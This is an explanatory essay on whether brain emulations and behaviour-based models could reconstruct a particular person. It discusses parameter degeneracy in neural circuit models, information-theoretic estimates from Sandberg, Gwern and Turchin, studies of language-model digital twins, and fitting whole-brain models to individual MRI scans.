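Even if researchers had mapped every connection and could record every neuron for as long as they liked, some parameters might remain undetermined. For example, if neurons A and B both connect to neuron C and always fire together, the recordings show their combined effect on C but not how much each contributes. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings are often not enough to fix a model's parameters uniquely. The recordings also cover only the situations the person was in at the time.

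In the workshop's second case, the modeller has extensive recordings but no map of the individual's wiring, only general knowledge of how such brains are organised. The modeller then cannot tell which of the person's connections produced the activity. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* describes a search that found around 4,500 versions of one small simulated network, all producing roughly the same activity. The problem is especially serious for memory because, if synapses store memories, a memory the person never recalled during the recordings might have left no trace in the data.

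The remaining case is the reverse. The modeller has a complete microscope reconstruction of one brain and general knowledge of how its parts behave, but no large-scale recordings from it. Someone trying to copy a person from a brain preserved after death would be in roughly this position. They would have that person's wiring but would have to infer the other parameters. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, say that realistic models of spiking networks are "necessarily underconstrained" even with the best available wiring data.

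General knowledge can fill some of these gaps. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* compares models of the part of a fly's brain that processes vision. Models with the full wiring but random values for the other parameters correctly predicted whether neurons responded more to light or dark, but did poorly at predicting which direction of motion they responded to most. When the researchers adjusted those parameters so that the network could perform a visual task, it predicted both. The wiring still mattered, because models trained on the task but given only the connections between cell types did poorly.

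This method works because the task gives the modeller information that is true of flies in general. It would be less useful for learning what is unique to one brain. Everyone needs to see motion, but no task common to all people would recover one person's childhood memories.

### Combining a connectome with some recordings

In the two-neuron example, a connectome alone cannot distinguish gains of 2 and 3 from gains of 1 and 6, because the wiring is the same in both cases. Recording one more signal would distinguish them. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) investigates how well combining a connectome with recordings works in larger networks.

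In one study, researchers used a simulated network, the "teacher", to stand in for a real brain. A second network, the "student", had the teacher's connectome but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as their gains. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring from real fruit flies: a circuit that controls movement in larvae, and one that keeps track of which way an adult's head is pointing.

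After matching only a small number of recorded neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance, but only when it had the connectome. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to form the neurons' signals. If a thousand neurons all follow mixtures of five patterns, recording a few well-chosen ones can reveal a lot about the others. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also found a way to estimate which neurons would be most useful to record.

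This is encouraging for large brains, because it suggests researchers might not have to record every neuron. But the number of patterns in a human brain over a lifetime could be very large. "Well above chance" is also a much lower standard than an accurate copy would have to meet. The only unknowns in these experiments were the properties of single neurons, whereas a modeller working from a real connectome would also be unsure how strong the synapses are.

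In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested a case in which the strengths were unknown. They used a simulated larval zebrafish, so they had the ground truth, a fully known correct answer to check a reconstruction against. An AI system wrote and repeatedly improved programs that predicted the activity of 36 units in the fish's visual and movement circuits. The system fitted these programs to the fish's responses to three patterns of moving stripes, and the researchers held back a fourth.

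The best program was almost perfect on new recordings of the three familiar patterns, but much worse on the fourth. It had largely missed the real connections between two groups of neurons and compensated by adding connections within one group that the fish did not have. The researchers then ran the search again with information about the circuit's organisation, including which connections existed but not how strong they were. The new best program did much better on the fourth pattern and correctly identified which connections were excitatory, which were inhibitory, and their relative strengths. The error in its estimates of how the units affected one another fell more than 30-fold.

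The experiment by Lueckmann and colleagues also shows how a fitness function can lead researchers to reject the correct circuit. When they ran the fish's true circuit without the signals from its eyes, the circuit's activity died away, and its predictions were worse than those of a crude rule that assumed activity would stay the same. Someone scoring candidate emulations of a human brain could make the same mistake if they recorded the brain's activity but not what the person was seeing and hearing.

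The zebrafish test was easier than a real one would be, because the researchers could observe all 36 units with very little noise. But information about wiring has also helped with real brain data. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues found that models with biological constraints predicted the effects of stimulating neurons with light better than generic networks did.

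### Why the search grows with the number of parameters

If each of *n* parameters can take *k* values, there are *kⁿ* combinations. In *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012) varied only eight parameters in a model of two neurons that help control a leech's heartbeat. Trying every combination took 10,485,760 simulations.

The lobster model had ten choices, three for the neurons and seven for the synapses. Twenty choices with five options each would give about 95 trillion circuits. Simulating them all on the computers that Prinz and colleagues used would take more than a million years. For a human brain with 10¹⁵ synapses and five possible strengths for each, the number of candidates would have about 700 trillion digits.

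Instead of trying every combination, modellers often use gradient descent, which starts with one candidate and repeatedly adjusts all its parameters in the direction that most improves the score. Engineers train artificial networks with billions of parameters this way. But gradient descent usually produces one good candidate without showing how many others would fit equally well. Running it again from different starting points can reveal some of them and so show that the first candidate is not the only good fit, but it does not search all the possibilities.

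The Carboncopies Foundation warns that the data and time needed for fitting tend to grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and asks how best to divide the work into parts. In the two-neuron chain, if each gain has ten possible values, there are 100 pairs to test. A researcher who has recorded the signal between the neurons can test ten values of *a* and then ten of *b*, for a total of 20. Twenty parameters with five values each give 95 trillion combinations, but if they form ten separate pairs, the modeller needs to test only 25 combinations per pair, or 250 in all.

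Testing a simulated brain part by part works only if researchers can record the signals entering and leaving each part. Small errors can also compound. If ten parts form a chain and the gain of each is 5 percent too high, the final output will be 63 percent too high. Modellers would therefore still have to test the assembled brain, and some errors might appear only when the parts interact.

### Why stimulating neurons narrows the candidates

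When neurons A and B tend to fire together, A might be driving B, B might be driving A, or a third neuron might be driving both. Longer recordings do not necessarily show which is right. If B responds when researchers stimulate A, they know that A affects B, directly or through other neurons. Stimulation can also separate the effects of two neurons that always fire together, and it can put a circuit into states that it would rarely enter by itself.

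*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Nejatbakhsh, 2026) gives this idea a mathematical basis. Its models explain the activity of many neurons through a smaller set of hidden variables. Passive recordings generally cannot identify those variables, but the paper proves that researchers can identify them with suitable stimulation, except for their order, scale and zero point, which are only matters of labelling. The models also predicted how monkey and human brains would respond to electrical stimulation not included in the fitting data.

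The most ambitious proposal of this kind is to stimulate and record every neuron in the worm *C. elegans*. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) argue that it is essentially impossible to work out how neurons affect one another from behaviour or ongoing activity alone, citing the lobster simulations as the reason. They want to measure how each neuron's output depends on its inputs, including combinations of inputs. The experiment on 23,433 pairs of worm neurons, mentioned earlier, captured only average effects of one neuron on another.

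Their plan has several steps:

1. Engineer worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making a light-sensitive protein. A flash of light then activates about two neurons per worm on average, and a different set in each worm.
2. Use automated equipment to place paralysed worms under a microscope, ten at a time.
3. Flash the light and record how the other neurons respond, using coloured labels to identify each one.
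4. Combine the results from thousands of worms into a model of how every neuron responds to its inputs.
5. Connect the model to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with that of real worms.

Haspel and colleagues estimate that one set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. But a worm's 302 neurons also form about 4.5 million groups of three, and testing one group per worm would take one set-up about 90 years.

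Haspel and colleagues aim to simulate a varied group of perhaps 1,000 worms that responds to stimulation as a group of real worms would. Even complete success would not produce a copy of an individual worm, because the pooled data, like the composite connectome of 1986, would not show what is unique to one animal. Researchers also could not paralyse a healthy person, alter their neurons and stimulate each neuron in turn.

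### Does it matter if all the good candidates behave alike?

A modeller may not need the true parameters. If every candidate that fits the data would also behave like the person in every situation, any of them would do. Even Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation allows the model's states to be labelled differently from the brain's. In the two-neuron chain, changing the gains from 2 and 3 to 1 and 6 halves the signal in the middle. This is equivalent to measuring the signal in different units, and it is harmless as long as nothing else depends on that signal.

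Many biological models are sloppy, which supports this argument. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* explains that a sloppy model's behaviour depends strongly on only a few combinations of its parameters. In the chain, the important combination is the product of the gains. If brains are sloppy too, modellers might be able to estimate the combinations that matter and ignore the rest.

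But a combination that is unimportant in one situation can become important in another. The table shows the chain's output for an input of 1 after some hypothetical changes.

| Change | Output with gains 2 and 3 | Output with gains 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| A drug halves both gains | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A drug lowers both gains by 0.5 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Learning raises the first gain by 1 | 9 | 12 |

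Experiments on crabs show that real circuits can be degenerate, meaning that different circuits can produce similar behavior. According to *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, the pyloric rhythm is very similar from animal to animal at moderate temperatures but differs at extreme ones. If the temperature is extreme enough, the rhythm breaks down, at a point that varies between individuals. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, says that all the animals cope remarkably well with large changes in their environment, and that the hidden differences appear only when conditions are extreme enough to make the circuit fail.

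Drugs and injuries can also reveal hidden differences. In *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response*, researchers used caesium to block one of the electrical currents in crabs' neurons. The effect varied substantially between animals, probably because some circuits relied on that current more than others. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* found that even a single model could resist a drug at one temperature and be sensitive to it at another. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* found that some animals coped better than others with the same neural injury because of differences in their synapses that had not been apparent before.

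A candidate with the wrong internal workings will not always perform worse in a new situation. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method for training artificial networks to solve familiar tasks in unusual ways. Some of these networks did better than the usual ones under difficult new conditions. Such an improvement would be welcome in a machine but not in a copy of a person, as the example of dyslexia showed.

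Learning may be the most important thing to test in an emulation, because the emulation might run for years after the copying. Two candidate emulations could give the same answers on the first day and gradually diverge because the same experience changed their synapses differently. Learning is also one of the harder things to test. Haspel and colleagues leave it out of their worm proposal because it takes longer than the minutes-long recordings they plan to make.

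Researchers can keep many of the candidates that fit, instead of only the highest-scoring one, and run them all in new situations. If the candidates all respond the same way, the choice between them may not matter, although they could all be wrong. Researchers can use any disagreements to choose the next experiment. For example, Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring their circuits to respond correctly to neuromodulators could reduce the number that pass. But these experiments require the original brain. If the person has died, nobody can find out how they would have responded, and researchers have only what was already recorded or preserved.

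## Could a person be reconstructed from records of behaviour alone?

Most people die without anyone scanning or preserving their brain, but many leave behind decades of messages, photographs and videos. Reconstruction from records means building a model of a person from these traces of behaviour, without a connectome or recordings of neurons. Whether such records could be enough depends on how much information it takes to specify a person, and estimates range from about 30 bits to 20 quadrillion.

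A bit is the information given by the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so identifying one of *N* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *N* bits.

### Sandberg's estimate of 63,000 years

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the Roadmap, doubts that anyone could rebuild a person from emails, life recordings, personality tests and a genome. In *How many persons can there be* (2012), he imagines a reconstructor with unlimited computing power and asks whether a person's behaviour would contain enough information. The calculation has six steps:

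1. A brain with 10¹¹ neurons has about 0.5 × 10²² pairs of neurons that could be connected.
2. It has about 10¹⁵ synapses. The number of ways to choose which 10¹⁵ pairs they connect is about 10^(7 × 10¹⁵), a 1 followed by seven quadrillion zeros.
3. Each factor of ten takes 3.32 bits, so picking out one wiring takes about 23 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits).
4. Many of these wirings would produce the same person. Sandberg assumes that two brains are the same person if they share 90 percent of their connections. There are 10^(1.4 × 10¹⁴) ways to choose which tenth of the connections to change and 10^(8.1 × 10¹⁴) ways to rewire them. Each person therefore covers 10^(9.5 × 10¹⁴) wirings.
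5. Dividing the total by this number leaves about 10^(6.0 × 10¹⁵) different people. Picking out one of them takes 20 petabits.
6. If someone's behaviour reveals 10 kilobits a second, 20 petabits takes 2 × 10¹² seconds, or about 63,000 years.

Sandberg bases the 90 percent rule on diseases that go unnoticed until a few tens of percent of the neurons in the affected area have died. He calls it optimistic, because losing a few crucial connections can do a lot of damage. But the exact percentage matters little. If brains that shared only half their connections counted as the same person, the same method would still give about 10 petabits, or 33,000 years.

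The assumed 10 kilobits a second is generous. Sandberg estimates that a person who twitched all of their roughly 639 muscles ten times a second would produce only a few kilobits a second. A typical day's email averages 41 bits a second, and collecting 20 petabits at that rate would take 15 million years. Even at a megabit a second, it would take 633 years. Only new and relevant information counts, so seeing someone repeat a habit adds little.

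Recording what a person sees and hears would capture far more data, perhaps 200 megabits a second. But two brains can learn different things from the same experience, so the reconstructor would also need to know the brain's starting state. The genome determines only part of that state, because much of the brain's early wiring is partly random.

### Closer than any living person

Ten years earlier, Sandberg (2002) had set a much easier standard in *Re: Reanimating life*, a mailing-list message. He guessed that an ordinary person leaves one piece of evidence an hour, such as a photo, an email or a government record, and that each provides about a million bits. Over a lifetime this comes to 6 × 10¹¹ bits. Specifying a mind at a single moment would take about 10¹⁶ bits, so the records would supply less than a ten-thousandth of that. He admitted to "picking numbers from the air".

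He then suggested that a simulation would be good enough if it were more like him than any other living person was. He took this to mean it had to be among the billionth of all possible states that were closest to his own. Picking out one part in a billion takes only about 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. By this standard, the records would contain 20 billion times the information needed.

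But being in the closest billionth makes sense as a standard only if the candidates are all realistic human minds, rather than all possible brain states. Suppose each of a brain's 10¹⁵ synapses is either strong or weak. A brain with random settings would match Sandberg's at about half of them, and the closest billionth of such brains would match at about 50.00001 percent. Even those brains would be mostly noise, and any human stranger would resemble Sandberg more.

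Being more similar to Sandberg than any other living person is still a low standard for a copy. The living person most similar to him presumably has none of his memories, and a copy could be slightly more similar without having them either. The difference between 30 bits and 20 petabits therefore comes mainly from Sandberg's definition of success, which was the best likeness in the world in 2002 and 90 percent of the wiring in 2012.

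### Gwern's case that people differ little

In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, the essayist Gwern suggests starting with a model of an average human brain and asking how many bits it would take to turn it into a particular person. Gwern argues that the number may be small, but accepts that reconstruction would be hopeless if a person were as complex as the Roadmap's spiking network, which needs 8,000 terabytes. Even someone who typed at 100 words a minute every waking moment of their life would produce only about 22 gigabytes of text.

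Gwern's best evidence that people are simpler than this comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who tried in 1986 to measure how much people remember. He tested people on text they had read and pictures they had seen, and estimated that they gain about 2 bits a second and lose about a billionth of their store each second. Gains and losses balance at 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. Other methods gave between 0.5 and 3.4 billion bits. Much of what people remember is common knowledge, such as the meanings of words, which a generic model would already contain.

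The table shows how the choice of target changes the answer if behaviour reveals 10 kilobits a second.

| What the reconstruction must get right | Information needed | Time at 10 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every connection | 23 petabits | 73,000 years |
| 90 percent of connections | 20 petabits | 63,000 years |
| Everything the person remembers, by Landauer's estimate | 2 gigabits | 56 hours |
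| Closer to the person than anyone alive, choosing among realistic minds | 30 bits | 0.003 seconds |

These times are useful only for comparison. In 56 hours nobody reveals everything they remember, because most of their behaviour is unrelated to most of their memories.

Gwern also points out that brains are highly redundant. Patients who lose an entire hemisphere to epilepsy surgery typically recover well, and old people remain themselves as their brains shrink. This suggests that far fewer than 10¹⁵ independent facts make someone who they are. But it doesn't help a reconstructor find those facts, because the surgical patient still has the other hemisphere, while the reconstructor has only records of behaviour.

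In twin studies of thousands of traits, genes explain on average about half the variation between people. A person's genome has about 5 million small differences from a reference genome, and a file of them might take only a few megabytes. But a genome contains no memories, and nobody would accept one identical twin as a copy of the other, even though their genomes are nearly the same.

People's traits are also easier to predict than they might expect. Researchers can estimate someone's personality from their Facebook "likes" about as accurately as an acquaintance can. Predictions from small samples of Facebook posts are weaker, explaining 13 percent of the variation in measured IQ and 9 to 17 percent of the variation in the main personality traits. Gwern agrees that IQ and personality scores would be nowhere near enough to preserve someone's identity.

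A commenter on *The case for lifelogging as life extension* argues from machine learning that much of the brain seems to learn how the world and the body work, which everyone has to learn in roughly the same way. The differences between people would then be comparatively small, consisting of preferences, personality and life history.

### The number of bits depends on the prior

Sandberg's 2012 count treats every possible wiring as equally likely, although almost none of them would make a working brain. A prior is what the modeller knows about human brains before looking at any data on the particular person. If the prior gives candidate *i* the probability *pᵢ*, the average information needed to identify the right one is

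*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

With 1,024 equally likely candidates, *H* is 10 bits. If general knowledge of brains rules out all but eight, and those eight are equally likely, *H* falls to 3 bits. This leaves the modeller less to find out about the person, even though the general knowledge isn't specific to that person.

The 20-petabit figure is therefore too high, because real brains are surely concentrated in a small share of the possible wirings. For example, if a neuron could connect only to a million others nearby, that limit alone would cut the 23 petabits to about 7.

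Getting from petabits down to Landauer's 2 gigabits is much harder. Even if the wiring were known, recording whether each of 10¹⁵ synapses was strong or weak would take 1 petabit. A prior that predicted 99 percent of these strengths correctly, with independent errors, would reduce this to about 81 terabits. To reach 2 gigabits, the prior could be wrong about only one synapse in 12 million.

General knowledge of brains is unlikely to be that accurate. But Gwern's argument doesn't require such accuracy, because two brains could store the same fact in different synapses. A reconstructor could aim to give a generic brain the person's memories and traits without reproducing the person's wiring. Someone who believes that a copy's behaviour must have the same internal causes as the original's would reject the result, however closely it matched the person's behaviour.

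Nobody knows how concentrated real brains are. Measuring this would take many human connectomes, and researchers do not yet have one.

### Why private memories are a separate problem

A good prior reduces the information a reconstructor needs from the records, but the records must still contain the rest. Suppose someone memorised a random four-digit code, told nobody and never used it. Specifying one of the 10,000 possible codes takes only about 13 bits, but a million emails on other subjects would not supply them. The same is true of a conversation with a friend who has since died, if the person never mentioned it and it left no trace in their behaviour.

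Gwern replies that a childhood memory someone cannot easily recall is probably not crucial to who they are. Any important influence should also be visible in its effects. If abuse by someone's parents left them unable to form romantic relationships, the records would show the lack of relationships, and the reconstructor would not need to know about the forgotten abuse.

This is a reasonable answer for forgotten events, but it does not cover memories that people recall often and keep to themselves. A reconstructor could also rarely infer a cause from its effect. Many different lives could lead to a lack of romantic relationships, just as many different circuits can produce the same rhythm. The reconstructor could give the model a plausible history, but it would probably be wrong.

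The diary example from Zanichelli and colleagues combines both problems. They blame the model's invented childhood memory on an information bottleneck, citing Sandberg's 2012 estimate that a diary contains far less information than is needed to specify its writer's brain. That is true of the brain's wiring, but the model would still have to invent the memory if people were as simple as Gwern thinks, because the diary doesn't mention it. A longer diary would help only if it included that memory.

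### Turchin's plan for collecting records

In *Digital Immortality*, Turchin (2018) proposes that people record themselves now so that a future superintelligent AI can reconstruct them. He calls this plan C, with extending life as plan A and freezing the body as plan B. He agrees that nobody could recover a connectome from behaviour, since he estimates that a brain contains 5,000 times as much data as a person produces in 70 years. The AI would instead look for a model that behaves the same way as the person.

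He proposes two standards for success. Under the strict standard, the copy may differ from the original by no more than a person changes during one night's sleep, which he puts at roughly 0.1 percent of their personal data. The mild standard allows as much loss as forgetting the past year, but requires that the person's social circle still recognise them. He thinks only the mild standard is realistic.

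Turchin starts from estimates such as Landauer's and sets a target of one gigabyte of memories. He supposes that most of this is junk and that about 10 megabytes of "essential memories" would be enough. That is roughly 10,000 pages, which he thinks someone could produce in 100 days of describing themselves. He doesn't test whether 10 megabytes would be enough, and the remaining 99 percent would include many memories people might want to keep.

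Because time is limited, Turchin wants people to start with facts that predict their behaviour, distinguish them from others and matter to them. This gives lower priority to facts such as the number of fingers someone has, which predicts a lot but is rarely distinctive, or the shape of a fingernail, which is distinctive but unimportant. His eight-day programme begins with collecting existing files and goes on to self-description, psychological tests, interviews with friends, brain-wave recordings and making art.

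Turchin notes that a record can identify someone without containing the information needed to reconstruct them. In his example, an expert can identify a writer by their handwriting, but nobody knows how to work back from the page to the skill that produced it. Turchin thinks a superintelligence might manage this, but no intelligence could recover a fact that left no trace.

He also estimates the plan's chance of success at 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent. He assigns a probability of one half to each of the six conditions the plan depends on, such as a benevolent superintelligence choosing to resurrect people, and multiplies them. The one-half values reflect ignorance of the real probabilities, so the result is a weak forecast. It also leaves out the chance that people collect the wrong data or that the data do not survive.

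Another possibility is to match only a person's important decisions. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* mentions a suggestion by a commenter named Nesov that one could upload someone without a scan by predicting such decisions for a possible person. This is a sensible basis for a fitness function because it gives no weight to trivia. In principle, 30 unrelated yes-or-no decisions, each equally likely to go either way, would single out one person in a billion.

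Important decisions are rare, and many are easy to predict from a person's circumstances, so each of those provides less than one bit of information about the person. Two candidate models could also agree on every past decision and differ on the next. If that decision depended on a private memory, such as a promise to a parent, a model without the memory could get it wrong.

### How well language models imitate individuals

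Researchers can already test part of this dispute by giving a language model information about a living person and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. Park and colleagues compared several kinds of information in the survey study described earlier. An AI also interviewed each participant for two hours, producing about 6,500 words on average. The table shows the figures already mentioned alongside those for the other methods.

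| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3 percent | 75 percent |
| Demographic details | 60.4 percent | 76 percent |
| Survey answers | 69.3 percent | 87 percent |
| Interview | 69.4 percent | 87 percent |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 percent | 92 percent |
| Interview and survey answers, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2 percent | 95 percent |
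| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 percent | 100 percent |

Some of these results support Gwern. Guessing the most common answer is right more than half the time, and a fairly short interview closes a good part of the remaining gap. When Park and colleagues removed 80 percent of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

The study also shows that a better prior can improve predictions. An open-weight model got 69.0 percent of the answers right, and 75.2 percent after training on other participants' answers to the same questions. It had the same information about each person both times, so the improvement came from learning how people's answers tend to go together.

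Predicting decisions was harder. Participants played games in which they chose how to share or invest real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models with interviews and surveys were wrong by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so knowing more about a person did not help. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. These were small decisions in artificial games, but the results are a bad sign for predicting a person's important decisions from what they say about themselves.

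*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public data set for building digital twins of individual people, contains the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. When people answered the same questions twice, their answers matched 81.7 percent of the time, with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the basic twins were 71.7 percent accurate, or about 88 percent of that benchmark. It adds that such figures don't establish how many measurements of real people a twin could replace.

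Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the source of the 0.20 correlation mentioned earlier. They invited people from the same data set to join 19 new studies, on subjects such as politics, privacy and luxury goods, and asked their twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by how far apart the two answers were, so an error of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 83 percent. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

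| Information given to the twin | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 62.9 percent | 0.00 |
| None, with a language model answering | 73.4 percent | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 74.6 percent | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8 percent | 0.20 |

The full set of answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over a model given no information about the person, and its advantage over giving the model demographic details was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation improved more, but a correlation of 0.20 explains only about 4 percent of the differences between people.

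The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different topics. Park and colleagues tested mostly political and social attitudes, which other survey answers predict well. Peng and colleagues deliberately tested new topics, which is closer to what a reconstructed person would face. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and found that the older GPT-4o corrected some distortions less well. Better models might therefore infer more from the same records, but the results on new topics suggest that 500 answers leave out a lot about a person.

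Private messages provide a longer record than surveys. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the volunteer whose friends could still tell him from his imitations had contributed 72,652 messages from about ten years. Training a model on the messages helped it copy his style, letting it search them helped it give his opinions, and doing both worked best. Adding older messages made the imitation's wording more like his up to about eight years back, after which the scores levelled off and fell slightly. Some of the oldest messages may no longer reflect who he is. A larger archive can therefore make it harder to reconstruct a person as they were at a particular time.

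### What the models invent

These studies mostly test opinions and style, and a model could do well on both without knowing what happened in the person's life. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) checked this on a book of 366 short first-person stories that a chatbot had drafted about her. For each day's story, the chatbot had a quotation, a template and two sample entries, but not her archive. An AI auditor then compared every story with her memoirs, talks and other writing.

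The auditor could confirm only 12 of the 366 stories. Another 227 put an unconfirmed scene in a real setting or among real people, 108 had no connection to the records, and 19 contradicted them. The false details included children she does not have. When newer models received excerpts from her archive, 83.3 percent of their stories still failed the check, compared with 100 percent without the excerpts.

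This is a single case, and Renze is both the author and the subject. Some of the unconfirmed stories might be true, and asking for an anecdote to fit a quotation encourages invention. Still, the models filled gaps in the record with plausible material, as Zanichelli and colleagues predicted would happen with the diary.

Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, found a similar gap with much better records. They described Turchin in a prompt as long as a book and corrected it repeatedly using his feedback. After about a month, he judged the model 70 percent correct on facts about his life and 20 percent accurate on his style and personality. Its ability to produce original insights like his was "near zero". The ratings are rough, but he could compare the answers with his own memories, which nobody could do for a person who had died.

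Developers could train a model to indicate when the records do not contain an answer. That would prevent false memories, but the model would still lack the person's memories that are missing from the records.

Records might be more useful as a supplement to a preserved brain. Matthew Barnett argues in *The case for lifelogging as life extension* that recordings could fill gaps left by damage during preservation or by Alzheimer's disease. The brain would supply most of the person, including memories they never shared. A reconstructor could also use the records to check an uncertain reading of the brain, for example by testing whether the model recognised a place the person had often photographed.

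## How well can brain models be fitted to living individuals now?

Neuroscientists already use fitness functions to match computer models to living people. The data come mostly from brain scanners, so the models represent whole regions rather than neurons. Researchers call them "whole-brain models" because they cover every region of the brain, or at least of the cortex (its folded outer layer), but none comes close to the minimum standard for an emulation.

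### From a brain scan to a score

One common design is the dynamic mean field model, which tracks the average activity of a large population of neurons and ignores the differences between them. Shahrzad, Gajawelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution With Purpose*, fitted models of this kind to 100 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans. They followed the same steps for each person:

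1. Divide the cortex into 400 regions, using a standard atlas.
2. Estimate how strongly each pair of regions is connected from a diffusion scan, a type of MRI that traces bundles of nerve fibres by how water moves along them.
3. Choose values for the model's parameters and simulate five minutes of activity in every region.
4. Convert the activity into the blood-oxygen signal that an MRI scanner would pick up.
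5. Calculate the simulated functional connectivity, which is how strongly the signals of each pair of regions are correlated.
6. Compare it with the functional connectivity measured while the person rested in a scanner.

In the third step, every region has an excitatory population of neurons and an inhibitory one. Let *Sᵢ* be the excitatory activity at the synapses of region *i*, on a scale from 0 to 1. It changes according to

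*τ dSᵢ/dt = −Sᵢ + (1 − Sᵢ) γ H(Iᵢ)*

The first term on the right makes the activity fade, and *τ* sets how slowly. The second term raises it. The function *H* turns the region's total input *Iᵢ* into a firing rate, and *γ* sets how much effect the firing has. The input is

*Iᵢ = B + wSᵢ − uRᵢ + G Σⱼ CᵢⱼSⱼ*

Here *B* is a constant background input, *w* is how strongly the region excites itself, *Rᵢ* is its inhibitory activity and *u* is the strength of that inhibition. The last term adds input from other regions. *Cᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection from region *j* to region *i*, and *G* scales all these connections together. The full model also includes random noise and a delay for signals between regions. The person's diffusion scan supplies *C*, and a search has to find the other values.

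The 400 regions form 79,800 pairs, so the fitness function calculates the correlation between two lists of 79,800 numbers, one simulated and one measured. This test is lenient because a model would still score a perfect 1 if the correlations between its regions were all half as strong as the person's. The score also does not account for timing. In slides about the work, Shahrzad and colleagues explain that the model has to match the statistics of the brain's activity, not predict the signal from moment to moment.

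### Searching for the best parameters

Researchers chose most of these parameters by hand before they automated the search. Maile, Saggar and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Implementing Evolutionary Optimization to Model Neural Functional Connectivity*, started from a 66-region model that scored 0.46 with its best hand-picked settings. They adjusted nine parameters with an evolutionary algorithm that tried 110 candidates at a time. The table shows the results of four separate searches, along with the values of two of the nine parameters.

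| Settings | Score | How strongly a region excites itself (*w*) | Coupling between regions (*G*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 0.465 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Search 1 | 0.521 | 0.52 | 3.2 |
| Search 2 | 0.526 | 0.62 | 4.3 |
| Search 3 | 0.533 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Search 4 | 0.532 | 0.0006 | 9.5 |

The last two searches have almost the same score, but regions excite themselves about 400 times more strongly in one than in the other. Maile and colleagues later ran 104 searches and got 104 different settings, all scoring better than the hand-picked one. This is the same degeneracy that Prinz and colleagues found in their lobster circuits. The best score, a correlation of 0.53, accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation between pairs of regions. The scans were averages over groups of people, so the model did not represent any particular person.

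Shahrzad and colleagues fitted a model to each person separately and used many more parameters. They grouped the 400 regions into seven networks, such as the visual network, and gave each network its own set of 20 parameters, for a total of 140. With 1,000 possible values for each parameter, there were 10⁴²⁰ possible combinations.

Their genetic algorithm kept a population of 100 candidates. In each generation it carried over the best 20 unchanged and replaced the other 80 with new ones, made by mixing the parameters of high-scoring candidates and changing about one parameter in ten at random. After 120 generations it had tried at most 12,000 candidates per person.

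The researchers compared a model in which all seven networks shared one set of 20 parameters with four ways of fitting 20 parameters for each network, or 140 in total. One search adjusted all 140 at once. The other three started from the shared values and let the networks' parameters vary in stages, holding the rest fixed. One started with networks involved in abstract and inward-directed thought and ended with those involved in vision and movement, another reversed that order, and the last used a random order.

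Giving each network its own parameters, instead of one set shared by all, improved the fit to individuals by far more than chance could explain. But the fit did not improve when the search freed the networks' parameters in random order.

### Does each model fit its own subject best?

For each person, Shahrzad and colleagues averaged the parameters fitted to the other 99 people, leaving out extreme values, and combined the averages with that person's own diffusion scan. Simulations using averages from the shared-set and all-at-once searches scored zero because their activity became unstable. Simulations using averages from the staged searches remained stable and still fitted the new person. The paper does not report whether a person's model fits that person's scan better than it fits other people's.

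An average can fail even if every setting in it was good. In the two-neuron chain, gains of 1 and 6 give an output of six times the input, and so do gains of 6 and 1. Averaging the two settings gives gains of 3.5 and 3.5, which produce an output of 12.25 times the input.

If parameters averaged over 99 other people fit someone well, they mainly describe what people have in common. Such averages are useful for building models that work for many people, but their success is not evidence that the parameters capture an individual. The researchers nevertheless say in their slides that good-fit parameters encode a subject's "unique brain activity signature". To show that, they would need to compare each model's fit to its own subject with its fit to other people, preferably using a second scan of the same subject.

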